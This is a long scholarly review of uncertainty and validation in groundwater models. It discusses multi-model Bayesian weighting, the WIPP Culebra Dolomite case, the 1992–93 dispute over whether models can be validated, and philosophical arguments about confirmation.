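Because a single conceptual model may be wrong, a modeller can use several. The best-known advocate of this approach is Shlomo Neuman, a hydrologist at the University of Arizona. He commented on Bredehoeft's 2003 article in the same journal, and their three-page exchange appeared under both names as *From Models to Performance Assessment* (Neuman and Bredehoeft, 2004). Neuman and Peter Wierenga had already described the approach at length in the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *A Comprehensive Strategy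 of Hydrogeologic Modeling and Uncertainty Analysis for Nuclear Facilities* (2003).

Neuman and Wierenga argued that a modeller who relies on one conceptual model risks both adopting an invalid model and ignoring valid ones. The resulting errors are typically much larger than those from poor parameter values, yet most analyses of uncertainty vary only the parameters. As an example, they cited James and Oldenburg, who varied both the parameters and the conceptual model when simulating the concentration of an industrial solvent at a point where people might be exposed to it. The results spanned orders of magnitude. Neuman and Wierenga also found that simple models did not give cautious answers in virtually all the cases they examined, and they rejected the idea that regulators can use such models to err on the side of safety.

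Under their strategy, the modeller proposes several conceptual models and discards those that conflict with the evidence. The modeller then calibrates the rest, compares their fit with a penalty for extra parameters, and combines their forecasts. The combination uses Bayes' theorem:

weight of a model = (prior × likelihood) / (sum of prior × likelihood over all the models)

The prior is the probability that the modeller gave the model before seeing the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the model were correct. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the models' forecasts.

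Models A and B fit the heads in the strip aquifer equally well, so if they start with equal priors, each keeps a weight of 50 per cent. The combined forecast is a decline of 1.5 m, with model A's 2 m and model B's 1 m both still possible. This reflects the uncertainty better than either modeller's forecast alone. If a gauge then measures a flow of 1,200 m³/day per kilometre of riverbank, with a standard error of 300, the weight of model A rises to about 97 per cent and the combined forecast to 1.97 m.

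Weighting the models goes wrong if neither is close to the truth. Suppose the recharge is really 0.002 m/day and the transmissivity 2,000 m²/day. The mound is still 2 m high, but the flow to each river is 4,000 m³/day per kilometre, and the wells will lower the head by only 0.5 m. If the gauge reads 4,000, the formula gives model B about a trillion times the weight of model A. The combined forecast is then 1 m, twice the true decline, and it looks almost certain. The weights show only which model is better, but the modeller may mistake them for evidence that the better model is good.

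A modeller would see that something was missing by checking each model's misfit to the data, but not by looking at the weights. Model B, for example, predicts a flow of 2,000 m³/day, nearly seven standard errors below the reading. This check detects only errors that have already affected the measurements, so it would miss an error about the granite wall for decades.

Enemark and colleagues found that the prior probabilities in the studies they reviewed always added up to one, which assumes that the set of models is complete. They regarded a complete set as practically unattainable. In *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research*, Batelaan, Enemark and colleagues (2022) recommend aiming for a complete set anyway, though they concede that this is "not fully achievable". A modeller could reserve some probability for "none of these", but could not calculate a forecast, or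 the likelihood of the data, under a model that nobody has thought of.

In practice, the sets of models have been narrower than they needed to be. Only 5 of the 59 studies varied all three of the aquifer's physical layout, the spatial pattern of its properties and the processes acting on it. Of the 26 that assigned prior probabilities, 21 gave every model the same one. This gives a far-fetched idea the same weight as a well-supported one, and the choice of prior can dominate the result when the data are weak. Only 30 of the studies tested their models at all.

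Enemark and colleagues suggest making alternative conceptual models deliberately different. If several geologists each draw the most likely arrangement of the rock, they may produce nearly the same picture. It can be more useful to ask one team for the most different pictures that fit the borehole data, such as one with a buried river valley and one without. The Carmichael coal mine in Queensland won approval on the basis of a conceptual model that predicted an acceptably small effect on springs of ecological and cultural importance. They note that the data supported at least one other explanation of how groundwater reached those springs.

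Neuman's approach does not refute Bredehoeft, and Neuman and Wierenga accepted the approach's main limit. They described the calculated margin of error as a lower bound and thought the actual error was probably larger by an unknown amount. *Uncertainty*, the manual for the widely used calibration program PEST, similarly warns that a forecast that depends on an unexamined assumption may be biased by an unknown amount. Bredehoeft cited Neuman's work in 2005 and still saw no ready remedy beyond more data and an open mind. Even so, using several models is better than using one, because it exposes at least some of the disagreement between models and shows which measurement would reduce it.

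### Whether the better model is a good one

A ranking of two models of the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) in New Mexico raises this question for a real site. WIPP is a repository for waste containing plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium, 655 m underground in a salt bed. The Culebra Dolomite, a water-bearing rock layer 8 m thick, lies about 450 m above the waste. If someone accidentally drilled into the repository, the Culebra would be the most likely route for contaminated groundwater to leave the site.

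The Culebra produced a clear surprise in Bredehoeft's sense. The 1996 licence application treated it as sealed off from the surface, with heads that would appear steady for as long as the repository operated. Later monitoring showed that the heads were rising and responded to rainstorms. Hydrologists revised the conceptual model so that, in a depression west of the site, the overlying rock does not seal the Culebra, and changes in head there spread eastwards to the site.

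Rashid and O'Malley (2026), in *Ranking Competing geologic interpretations via foundation-model-assisted generative hydrologic inversion*, tested whether measured heads would support the revision. They gave ChatGPT's image generator a written description of each version and an outline of the area, and it drew maps of how easily water moves through the rock. Neural networks learned the patterns in each set and used the heads measured in 32 wells in 2000 to infer a suitable map. A flow program then calculated the heads each inferred map would produce.

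The revised model's typical error was about 3.8 m and the original's was about 4.3 m, while the measured heads ranged over about 28 m. The revised model's error was nearly 12 per cent smaller, and it remained more accurate when Rashid and O'Malley added random noise to the heads 99 times. But its error was still 7.6 times the assumed measurement error of 0.5 m, compared with 8.6 times for the original.

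Bayesian weights would hide this. If the errors at the 32 wells were independent and had a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the scores would imply odds of more than 10¹⁰⁰ to one for the revised model. A modeller who instead estimated the size of the errors from the misfit would get odds of about 50 to one. Both figures compare only these two models. Rashid and O'Malley say that one candidate must have the smallest error even if all of them omit something important.

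The evidence for the revised model is also weaker than the consistent ranking suggests. The same 32 heads were used to infer the maps and to score them, so the scores measure fit, not prediction. The 99 noisy versions all came from one set of measurements, so they show only that the ranking is insensitive to small errors. In a trial on 595 invented cases, the most faithful description beat a less exact one in 58.5 per cent of cases and a badly mismatched one in 82.5 per cent. The method was therefore right on average but often wrong in individual cases, so its ranking for WIPP could be wrong.

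The comparison also left out most of what had changed in the conceptual model. The two prompts differed mainly in a request for branching channels of conductive rock. The flow program calculated steady heads with no rainfall entering from above, so it could not represent the rising heads and the response to storms that had prompted the revision. The result supports a map with connected channels over a smoother one, but the monitoring is still the stronger reason to prefer the revised model.

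A simple baseline would have helped show whether 3.8 m is a good result. Rashid and O'Malley set the heads along three edges of the model by fitting a sloping plane to the measured heads, but they did not report how well the plane alone predicted the heads in the wells. If it predicted them about as well as the model did, the maps added little to the model's accuracy.

Pumping from a private well south of the same site accidentally provided a harder test of some other models. In 2013 and 2014, the well, which probably supplied water to the oil and gas industry, lowered heads in the Culebra by more than 25 m. Thomas, Kuhlman and Ward (2017), in *Anthropogenic influences on groundwater in the vicinity of a long-lived radioactive waste*, added this pumping to the 100 versions of the Culebra model behind the repository's safety assessment. Modellers had selected those 100 from 1,000 by calibrating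 them to water levels from 2007 and nine pumping tests, so all 100 fitted the past acceptably.

Thomas and colleagues did not know how much the well had pumped, so they chose the rate that gave each version its best fit. They measured the fit with a coefficient equal to 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model no better than the average observed decline. Across the 100 versions it ranged from 0.9 down to −1.0, so some of the calibrated models did worse than that average. The best-fitting pumping rates ranged from about 40 to 540 m³/day, compared with the well's reported annual average of about 350 m³/day.

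The pumping also changed the result that matters for safety. With pumping, water took an average of 4,500 years to travel from above the waste to the site boundary, rather than 10,400, and its path reached the boundary more than 2 km farther west. These figures are not forecasts of when radioactive material would arrive, because Thomas and colleagues assumed that the pumping would go on indefinitely and left out the processes that slow a contaminant down.

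Federal rules required modellers to assume that existing land use near the site would continue for 10,000 years. The private well invalidated that assumption within about two decades of the 1996 application. Neither model in the 2026 ranking includes pumping, so both would have missed the decline entirely, including the one with the better score.

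## The 1992–93 exchange over whether groundwater models can be validated

By the early 1990s, postaudits had linked failed forecasts in Nebraska, Idaho and Colorado to faults that calibration had not revealed. Government agencies were nevertheless asking hydrologists for "validated" models. In 1992 Konikow and Bredehoeft argued in *Advances in Water Resources* that groundwater models cannot be validated and that hydrologists should stop using the word. The French hydrologist Ghislain de Marsily and his colleagues P. Combes and P. Goblet defended validation in the same volume.

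### What agencies meant by "validated"

Much of the demand for validation came from agencies that managed or regulated nuclear waste. Nordstrom, in *Models, validation, and applied geochemistry* (2012), recalls that these agencies thought they had to prove to the public that a repository would never do harm. Part of the proof was a model of a leaking repository, so critics asked how anyone knew the model was any good. Sweden's nuclear inspectorate began planning international comparisons of such models in 1980, and a series of validation projects followed.

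Nordstrom collected the official definitions of validation. In 1982 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) required confirmation that a model gave "a good representation of the actual processes occurring in the real system". In 1986 the US Department of Energy required a determination that the model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In 1990 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined validation as assurance that a model was "a correct representation of the process or system for which it is intended".

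None of these definitions specifies who decides whether a representation is good, or how. Nordstrom adds that anyone who already knew the correct representation would not need the model. He also points out that agencies paid consultants to validate models, and that a consultant with a large contract was unlikely to report that the job was impossible.

Konikow and Bredehoeft took validation to mean a guarantee that a model is "a correct representation of the physical world". The wording comes from Andréassian's 2023 review of the dispute, *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*. This is close to what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for, but stricter than the IAEA's "good representation", since a model can be good without being correct. The 1992 argument is therefore strongest against the strictest official definition. Andréassian complains that "correct" is as vague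 as "valid" and that neither side defined its terms clearly.

### The argument against the word

Konikow and Bredehoeft start from the premise that a groundwater model embodies a scientific hypothesis. The hypothesis covers much more than the flow equation. In the Arizona model, for instance, Anderson also assumed that one layer could represent three and that compacting clay released a negligible amount of water.

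Their next premise, taken from the philosopher Karl Popper, is that tests can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. Suppose a model predicts that the water table will fall by 10 m, and it does. This does not prove that the model is correct, because a different model could have predicted the same fall. But if the water table falls by only 2 m, something in the prediction must have been wrong.

Refuting a groundwater model is harder than the Popperian argument suggests, because a prediction may fail due to wrong assumptions about pumping rather than a fault in the model. Nordstrom, who agrees with Konikow and Bredehoeft about the word "validation", concedes that the measurements may also be unreliable, or that the calculation may contain an error even though the underlying concept is right.

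In another sense, refuting a groundwater model is too easy. Every model simplifies the rock, so it is false in some detail before anyone tests it. If any mismatch counted as a refutation, hydrologists would have to reject all their models, including the useful ones. They have to decide how large an error to tolerate, and they cannot derive that limit from Popper's logic.

The third premise, nonuniqueness, makes the case more concrete because hydrologists can often construct another model that fits the same data, as with the two models of the aquifer between the rivers. Models that fit the same data can still give very different forecasts.

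Konikow and Bredehoeft divided the errors in applied models into conceptual deficiencies, numerical errors and poor parameter estimates. Verification, which means checking a computer program against an exact solution, can expose only the numerical errors. A verified program will still give a wrong answer if, for example, the modeller has left out a river.

The last premise is that the public takes "validated" to mean that a model is correct, though a modeller may mean only that it passed a certain test. A survey could check this, but Nordstrom supports it with a thought experiment instead. He asks whether you wouldn't feel more comfortable with a model that had been "validated" than with one that had been "provisionally accepted".

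The conclusion that hydrologists should drop the word also depends on this last premise. If the public understood "validated" to mean "passed a test", modellers could use it harmlessly even though they can never prove a model correct. Anderson's 1968 report shows why the authors were worried. He called his model a valid representation of the years used in calibration. That claim was limited and defensible, but a farmer or an official could easily have read it as an endorsement of the forecast.

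### The Dakota Aquifer

Konikow and Bredehoeft used three case histories to show that calibration does not give a unique answer. The cases were the Dakota Aquifer of South Dakota, the bedded salts of New Mexico, and the Coachella Valley, where the storage coefficient that fitted the early records failed once the recharge water reached dry sediment.

The Dakota Aquifer is a sandstone under thick shale. Its water was under so much pressure that most of the early wells flowed without pumps, and by 1909 drillers had sunk more than 1,000 of them. N. H. Darton, who mapped the region, attributed the pressure to the height of the Black Hills in the west. Water entered the sandstone there, at 3,000 to 4,000 feet above sea level, and travelled hundreds of miles east beneath the shale. Geology textbooks used Darton's drawings to explain artesian wells in general.

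Later hydrologists doubted that the sandstone could have delivered so much water from so far away. The water balance for the aquifer is

water discharged = release from storage in the sandstone + leakage through the shale and other confining layers + inflow from the Black Hills + inflow from deeper limestone

and every term on the right had its supporters. In 1928 one geologist, Russell, pointed out that the sandstone in the wells differed in age from the outcrops in the Black Hills. He proposed that the weight of overlying sediment was squeezing water out of separate lenses of sand. Meinzer suggested in the same year that the sandstone's pores shrank slightly as the pressure fell, which is the origin of the modern idea of storage in a sealed aquifer. In 1968 Swenson argued for the limestone. Darton had mentioned leakage through the shale, but did not know how large it was, and his successors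 largely forgot about it.

Bredehoeft, Neuzil and Milly (1983) revived the idea in *Regional Flow in the Dakota Aquifer*. They built a series of computer models, starting with one aquifer beneath one leaky layer and adding the other rocks in stages. In the models, most of the water entered and left the sandstone through the confining layers before anyone drilled wells, and most of the water released from storage since then came from those layers too.

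Later figures support this account. According to the Groundwater Project's *Storage Depletion in a Thick Confining Layer*, the aquifer discharged about 19.7 cubic kilometres of water up to 1980, of which only about 0.4, or 2 per cent, came from storage in the sandstone. Most of the rest came from the adjacent confining beds, which hydrologists had represented as a seal.

A modeller who treated the shale as watertight could still have matched the falling heads by adjusting something else. Raising the sandstone's storage coefficient was one option, but it would have had to be about 50 times too high to supply all the water, and a hydrologist might well have noticed. Extra inflow from the Black Hills would have been harder to rule out, because even in 1983 the only published measurements of the sandstone's conductivity came from about 300 outcrop samples and tests at two wells.

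Measurements also counted against the leaky model. Bredehoeft and colleagues tested the shale in boreholes and in the laboratory and found it 10 to 1,000 times less conductive than their models required. To explain the difference, they proposed that most of the leakage went through fractures the tests had missed. A strict follower of Popper might say they were rescuing their hypothesis from the evidence against it.

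They did, however, test the leaky model in another way, by simulating how sulfate would move through the system. The simulated sulfate agreed reasonably well with what chemists had found in the groundwater, and they wrote that this "increases confidence" in the model. Nine years later, Bredehoeft's opponents used almost the same words to defend validation.

### The New Mexico salts

The salt beds that house the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant raise the even more basic question of whether the usual flow law applies. When researchers left boreholes open in the New Mexico salt, brine seeped in. Engineers had once regarded salt as an ideal place for nuclear waste because it seemed dry and practically impermeable; flowing water would have dissolved the beds long ago.

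One explanation is that the salt is very slightly permeable and the brine obeys Darcy's law. If so, the early seepage through each unit area of the borehole wall is

q = Δh √(K Sₛ / πt)

where Δh is the difference in head between the salt and the open hole, K is the hydraulic conductivity, t is the time since drilling, and Sₛ is the specific storage, the volume of water that a unit volume of rock releases when the head falls by one unit. K and Sₛ appear only as a product. A modeller who makes K ten times higher and Sₛ ten times lower will therefore calculate exactly the same early seepage.

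The predictions of the two versions diverge later. In the more conductive salt, the drained zone spreads ten times as far in a given time. Once that zone is much wider than the hole, the seepage depends mainly on K, so the more conductive version predicts several times as much brine. Another modeller might assume that all the brine came from cracks that drilling had made in the salt near the hole, in which case the seepage would eventually stop. All three accounts could fit the data from a short experiment, but engineers would get three different answers about how wet the repository will become.

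An international validation project called INTRAVAL used some of the New Mexico measurements. *INTRAVAL phase 2, test case WIPP-I Modeling brine migration in rock salt* concluded that Darcy's law does describe the brine, provided the model also includes changes in the salt's structure, which can alter its porosity and permeability. This supports the law, but a modeller could easily have omitted those structural changes.

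Beauheim and Roberts (2000) again revised the account of the salt in *Hydrology and Hydraulic Properties of a Bedded Evaporite Formation*. They described how water can move through layers of anhydrite, a related mineral, and through at least some of the impure salt. Pure salt may have no connected pores. A model that used one average conductivity for the whole formation might match the total seepage into a borehole that crossed several layers and still be wrong about seepage into a room cut mostly into one of them.

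### The reply from de Marsily, Combes and Goblet

De Marsily, Combes and Goblet thought Konikow and Bredehoeft had taken Popper too far. In the passage Andréassian quotes, they wrote that groundwater flow models rest on two concepts, mass balance and Darcy's law. Nobody seriously expects an experiment to overthrow the conservation of mass. They described Darcy's law as an empirical observation that holds in a huge number of cases, with a few special exceptions that seldom matter.

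They accepted that a model's geometry and parameters remain uncertain, and considered this the reason for validating it. In their view, a modeller should test the model by predicting data that were not used to calibrate it. A failed prediction shows where the model needs refining, and a successful one increases confidence in it. They thought this added confidence was worth having even though it falls short of certainty.

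The first half of this reply is weaker than it looks, because Konikow and Bredehoeft could accept that mass balance and Darcy's law are beyond doubt and still deny that anyone can validate a model of the Dakota Aquifer. The rival explanations of where the Dakota's water came from differed over which rocks it came through, not over whether water is conserved. Even Darcy's law needed qualification in the New Mexico salt, so the special exception covered a proposed repository for plutonium.

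De Marsily himself soon put less weight on the physics. In *Quelques réflexions sur l'utilisation des modèles en hydrologie* (De Marsily, 1994), he discussed a model of river basins that contains all the standard equations for water on and under the ground. Its parameters are averages over large blocks of land, and modellers obtain them by fitting. He argued that these parameters have little to do with any property measurable in a soil sample, even one with the same name. In his view, such models were only improved neural networks, justified solely by having learned to reproduce past observations.

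He therefore borrowed the three unities of classical tragedy to set strict limits on the use of fitted models. Under unity of place, a model applies only to the area where the modeller fitted it. He joked that anyone who extrapolated to another area deserved life imprisonment. Under unity of action, the processes must stay the same, so a model fitted to one pollutant cannot predict the spread of another. Under unity of time, a model of nitrate in farm soil becomes useless if farmers start ploughing to a different depth.

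These rules would have prevented many of the forecasts that Konikow and Bredehoeft criticised. They are also strict enough to rule out much of what planners want from a model, since planners usually consult one when they intend to change something.

De Marsily proposed a different method for a nuclear repository, because nobody can calibrate a model on leaks that may not happen for thousands of years. The modeller describes the rock in detail, measures each process separately and generates many possible versions of the site. The modeller then uses field experiments to test this collection of versions, not to fit it. De Marsily would call the collection validated if about 95 per cent of the results fell within two standard deviations of its predictions and the results did not all lie on the same side of the average.

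This standard is more definite than any of the official ones, though it takes many experiments to apply. Suppose the modeller's ranges are too narrow and contain only 80 per cent of outcomes. If the experiments are independent, the model still has about a one in three chance of passing a test that requires all five results to fall inside the ranges. With 20 experiments and one permitted miss, that chance drops to about 7 per cent.

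De Marsily claimed that a model validated in this way could be used for other places, processes and times. On this point he disagreed with Konikow and Bredehoeft about substance as well as terminology. His claim holds only if the detailed description already includes everything that will matter later, and he admitted that nobody yet knew whether the approach would work in practice.

### The rejoinder and the 1993 editorial

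Konikow and Bredehoeft answered in the same volume with *Reply to comment by G. de Marsily, P. Combes, and P. Goblet* (1992). As Andréassian reports, they repeated that calling models valid misleads the public and added that it makes hydrogeologists "look foolish to our scientific colleagues". But they agreed that postaudits were useful.

Bredehoeft and Konikow (1993) took the argument to a wider professional audience in *Ground-water models*, an editorial in the journal *Ground Water*. They acknowledged that Popper's view of science was not the only one, though they and many other scientists shared it. Most of their argument now concerned the public. They argued that calling a model validated gives it an "aura of correctness" that few modellers would claim for their own work, and that caveats cannot remove this aura because people already have their own understanding of the word. They wanted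 hydrologists to give up the term "verification" for the same reason.

The admission about Popper matters less than it might seem, because a hydrologist can reject Popper's philosophy, believe that successful tests make a model more probable, and still agree that "validated" gives the wrong impression.

### How much of the dispute was about words

The two sides agreed on more than the titles of their papers suggest.

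| | Konikow and Bredehoeft | De Marsily, Combes and Goblet |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone prove a site model correct? | No | No |
| Should modellers test it on new observations? | Yes | Yes |
| What does a successful test show? | Reliability, to a limited extent | Grounds for more confidence |
| What may be wrong with the model? | Concepts, numerical solution, parameters | Geometry and parameters |
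| May modellers call the test "validation"? | No | Yes |

The last row is a disagreement about vocabulary. The third row could have been a serious disagreement, because on a strict reading of Popper a successful test gives no positive support at all. De Marsily understood his opponents in this strict sense, and reported their view as being that even a successful validation is no evidence for trusting a model's predictions.

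They were milder in their closing paragraph, where they wrote that the usual testing of a model is "only a limited demonstration" of its reliability. A limited demonstration is still evidence, though how much support it gives depends on the test. On this point the two sides differed in emphasis.

Andréassian thinks they also talked past each other because a model can be good at explaining how an aquifer works or at predicting what it will do, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The Silkeborg motorway model, for example, gave a good prediction of the pumping needed even though its geology was imperfect. De Marsily and his colleagues appealed to explanation when they invoked Darcy's law and to prediction when they asked for tests on unseen data.

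The real disagreement is in the fourth row. A modeller can hope to correct the geometry and parameters through repeated testing if only those are in doubt, but can't list everything that might need correcting if the model may also be missing a process.

### Whether the reply deals with wrong conceptual models

The reply deals with part of the problem. De Marsily and his colleagues used "geometry" to mean the structure of the model, so the term would cover errors such as a missing clay layer or a misplaced boundary. A test on unseen data can expose such an error if the error affects those data. The test would probably not expose the granite wall described earlier, because the wall's effect on the wells stays below measurement error for decades.

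The Coachella model is the most damaging example for the reply because Swain gave it the kind of test that de Marsily and his colleagues recommended. He checked it against six years of measurements that were not used to calibrate it. The model passed, but those years were too similar to the calibration period to reveal its fault.

Vit Klemeš, a river hydrologist, had proposed harder tests in 1986. According to Andréassian, the easiest of his four levels calibrates and tests the model on separate periods from the same place, much as Swain did. At a harder level, the modeller calibrates on dry years and tests on wet ones, or the reverse. That test might have exposed Coachella's storage problem, but it would have needed a period of very heavy recharge, and the record contained none. Klemeš later wrote privately that he had expected modellers to avoid his tests because those with a model to sell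 knew it would fail.

The National Research Council's *The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (1996) applied Konikow and Bredehoeft's three sources of error in its review of the Energy Department's 1992 safety assessment of the repository. The committee warned that rival conceptual models might give nearly the same results during a short field test but very different results over the life of the repository. Varying the parameters would not reveal a missing process, because every run would omit it.

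Measured heads suggested that water in the Culebra Dolomite, the water-bearing layer above the waste, flowed from north to south. The water also became less salty in that direction, and geochemists knew of no plausible process that would cause this in a sealed layer. Water levels had been rising for years without an adequate explanation. These observations led the National Research Council committee to conclude that parts of the conceptual model might be wrong, and that any model calibrated without vertical leakage would have to contain compensating errors if the leakage was real. Hydrologists later revised the view that the Culebra was sealed.

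This episode gives some support to both sides. As Konikow and Bredehoeft would have predicted, a good match with measured heads did not settle how the Culebra worked. But a comparison with a different kind of data revealed that something was wrong, and de Marsily and his colleagues had asked modellers to test their models against data they had not used. Like the sulfate in South Dakota, the chemistry was more informative than another few years of head measurements would have been.

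In 1993, Carrera and colleagues were more pessimistic about describing underground rock accurately, but less troubled by the word "validation". In Andréassian's summary, they called the hope of an accurate description "absurdly utopic". Much of the evidence is qualitative, so modellers have to use judgement, which results in several equally likely models. They thought that whether a model was called "valid" probably depended more on the modeller's background than on the facts.

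Carrera and colleagues suggested choosing among candidate models by examining the pattern of each model's errors, asking whether its fitted parameters are reasonable and stable, and calculating formal measures of its merit. They preferred models with few parameters. This is good practice, and checking the parameters would catch a fitted storage value 50 times too high for a sandstone. But these methods only compare models that somebody has proposed, so they cannot identify a process that everyone has missed. Carrera and colleagues also recommended thinking of models as simple theories about nature, partly to make the argument less dramatic.

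De Marsily and his colleagues therefore have a good answer to the problem of wrong concepts for a forecast of a few years under familiar conditions, because the test would probably have revealed a missing important process. That answer is inadequate for a forecast that spans centuries or involves a large change in pumping. The surprises Bredehoeft later described in *The conceptualization model problem* are a reason not to assume that only geometry and parameters need correcting.

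Giving up the word "validation" does not solve the problem either, because a model that leaves out a process makes the same wrong forecast whatever the tests it has passed are called.

### What became of the word

The US Geological Survey quickly sided with its own hydrologists. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04*, dated 5 February 1993, the acting chief of its groundwater office urged all model users to read the 1992 paper carefully and told staff to adopt its terminology in their reports. The memorandum reproduced the paper's list of substitute terms: model testing, model evaluation, model calibration, sensitivity testing, benchmarking, history matching and parameter estimation.

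The acting chief conceded that changing the terms would not alter how much confidence a model deserved. The change was meant to convey the right level of confidence to readers and to remind the agency's own modellers of it. That is a sensible reason for the change, and the new terms are also more informative, since a reader who learns that a model has undergone "history matching" knows what the modeller did.

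These terms are not direct replacements, however. Calibration, history matching and parameter estimation all describe fitting a model, and benchmarking usually means comparing computer programs. "Model evaluation" comes closest to what an official needs, but it names the activity rather than the result. An official deciding whether to license a repository would still have to ask whether the model was good enough.

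The Department of Energy reached a similar position on the word "validation" in July 1994, after a two-and-a-half-day meeting in Denver about models of Yucca Mountain. No official summary seems to exist, but Nordstrom recorded his impressions. Participants generally agreed that nobody could validate a model of the whole repository, although many thought that small-scale processes could be partially validated. The consensus was against using the word, and the favourite substitute was "confidence-building". De Marsily and his colleagues had also aimed to increase confidence, but they had called the process validation.

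The word "validation" remained in use after the memorandum and the meeting. *Ground Water* reprinted the editorial in July 2012 as one of the ideas that had influenced generations of hydrogeologists, with new comments by its authors, *Reflections on our Model Validation editorial* (2012). That same month, Nordstrom was still urging scientists to avoid the word. In 2023, Andréassian doubted that colleagues would ever change their habits, and compared the effort to drop the word to the Académie Française's struggle against English words in French. He kept "validation" and began his own definition by stating that validating models is possible and necessary.

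## What a successful test can establish

After the 1992–93 exchange, both sides could agree that a successful test supports a model without proving it correct, but neither had explained how much support a test gives. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system, and that a successful test can only confirm it to some degree. The philosopher Parker (2020) counted more than 1,800 citations of their article by August 2019 in *Model Evaluation*, and proposed a different target for testing.

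### Why a match cannot prove a model

Oreskes and colleagues take "verify" to mean "establish as true". They hold that this is possible only in a closed system, such as arithmetic, where nothing outside the stated terms can affect the result. Their example of an open system comes from ordinary life, and is the promise "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, you discover that the speaker has gone out, and you decide that the statement was false. Later you learn that she left the house because her mother had died. The statement was incomplete, because it made no allowance for emergencies.

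Groundwater models are open partly because modellers have measured conductivity in only a few places, usually on a much smaller scale than a model cell. The flow equation also averages over individual pores, and the measurements themselves depend on assumptions. In her 2003 essay, Oreskes grouped the gaps under concepts, equations and parameters, and stressed that an open model is not necessarily a bad one.

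The promise in the example was false as a prediction of where the speaker would be, whatever her excuse. It was true only as a report of her intentions. A groundwater forecast is a prediction, so hydrologists can check it in a postaudit when the date arrives, as Konikow did in Arizona. Because the groundwater system is open, they cannot guarantee beforehand that nothing outside the model will interfere, which is a serious obstacle to certifying a nuclear repository.

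To get a prediction out of a model, a modeller needs extra assumptions, called auxiliary hypotheses, such as how much people will pump. Errors in these assumptions can make a good model fail a test. Errors can also cancel out and let a bad model pass, and Oreskes and colleagues say that there is often no way to tell when this has happened. They are right to say "often" and not "always", because rerunning the model with the recorded pumping removes one source of doubt.

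They next argue that when two models give the same results, a problem called nonuniqueness, a modeller can choose between them only on grounds other than evidence, such as simplicity or personal preference. This is often too strong for groundwater models, because another kind of measurement, such as the flow to the rivers beside the strip aquifer, can distinguish between the models. The claim holds where such a measurement is impossible or would come too late to be useful.

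The last step in the argument is that matching heads don't prove a model correct. The speaker said she would stay home if it rained. Finding her at home doesn't show that it is raining, because she may have stayed in on a fine day to work on an important paper. Inferring that a model is correct because its predicted heads match the measured ones is the same mistake, which logicians call affirming the consequent. This step is sound, and it would be enough to rule out proof even without the others.

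### How much support a match gives

Finding the speaker at home is still some evidence of rain. Suppose it rains on 30 days in every 100. If she stays home on all of those days and on 20 per cent of the dry ones, she is home on 30 wet days and 14 dry days, so finding her there raises the probability of rain from 30 to 68 per cent. If she stays home on 90 per cent of dry days, the probability rises only to 32 per cent.

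A successful test gives a model more support when a wrong model would have been less likely to pass. Six more years of similar water levels were an easy test for the Coachella model, because a model with the wrong storage coefficient for dry sediment could also pass it.

Oreskes and colleagues say that more numerous and more varied observations make it more probable that the concept behind a model is sound, though they do not calculate degrees of confirmation. This emphasis on variety put them at odds with Davis and co-workers, who had written guidance on testing models of nuclear repositories. Davis's group thought that tests irrelevant to the regulations wasted resources and could lead modellers to reject a model that was good enough for its purpose. Oreskes and colleagues conceded that this may sometimes happen, but replied that success under varied conditions supports the model's concept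 and that failures show where the model stops working.

### Whether the argument proves too much

The objection from affirming the consequent applies to every general claim in empirical science, including Darcy's law, as Oreskes and colleagues accept. Nordstrom traces the underlying problem to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that logic cannot justify reasoning from past experience to the future. If Hume is right, the problem is as serious for eclipse forecasts as for groundwater forecasts, so it gives no reason to trust groundwater models less than the rest of science.

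A better reason for caution is the kind of system hydrologists have to predict. Oreskes examined sciences with a good record of prediction and found that they mostly deal with a few measurable quantities or events that repeat. An eclipse involves three bodies of fixed size on regular orbits. Weather is far more complicated, but the US National Weather Service issues some 10 million forecasts a year, so forecasters have had many chances to learn from their mistakes. A hydrologist who makes a 50-year forecast for one basin may not live long enough to learn from the result.

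She also gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly put the Earth at the centre of the universe but predicted the positions of the planets well for centuries. Its predictions were more accurate than those of Copernicus's system until Kepler introduced elliptical orbits. This accuracy did not make the theory true, but an astronomer who only wanted to know where Mars would appear next month was sensible to use it.

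Oreskes went too far in writing that sciences of complex, non-repeating systems, such as geology, have no record of predictive success. The Silkeborg motorway forecast is a counterexample, although one success is a very limited record.

Nordstrom objects to the word "validation" even when a test succeeds. In 1971 a geochemist calculated that water in a shallow limestone aquifer should have dissolved as much calcite as it could hold, and measurements agreed. Nordstrom calls this test helpful, but argues that "validation" is the wrong word if you have to validate a model repeatedly. That does not follow, since a car that passed its safety inspection last year needs another one this year. His stronger point is that the same geochemical model was inadequate in many other ways and might fail elsewhere. Any report of a successful test should therefore state the conditions in which the model passed.

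### What a decision-maker needs

Suppose a town council can build a pipeline for $10 million, or rely on its wells and lose $50 million if they run dry. On those figures alone, the pipeline is worth building if the chance of dry wells exceeds 20 per cent. The council can make this decision without proof that its groundwater model is correct, but it needs an estimate of the probability that the wells will run dry, and knowing that the model is well confirmed does not provide one.

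Oreskes and colleagues recommend describing a model's fit as excellent, good, fair or poor, and comparing it with other models of the same site. These terms are more honest than "validated", and a reader can ask what "good" means. However, they describe the model's past performance, so the council still has to work out what that implies for its wells.

Parker objects to confirming models because it makes little sense to ask how probable it is that a simplified model is true when modellers already know that it is false. Users who believe that a test has confirmed "the model" may also trust results that the test did not cover. For example, a council might see accurate forecasts of water levels and then rely on the same model for the speed of a plume, which was not tested. Parker's (2017) conference abstract, *Let's not confirm (or falsify) our models*, proposed testing hypotheses about what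 a model is adequate for, and suggested that this would help to prevent what she called "confidence creep".

### Standards short of truth

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that science should aim for empirical adequacy, or agreement with what people can observe, because truth is out of reach. Oreskes and colleagues allow that a calibrated model might be called empirically adequate, but describe the adequacy as "forced". When modellers check such a model against withheld data, the match is usually poor, so they adjust the model again, and the test becomes further calibration. Van Fraassen's standard also requires more than a match with the record, because it covers everything observable, including future events.

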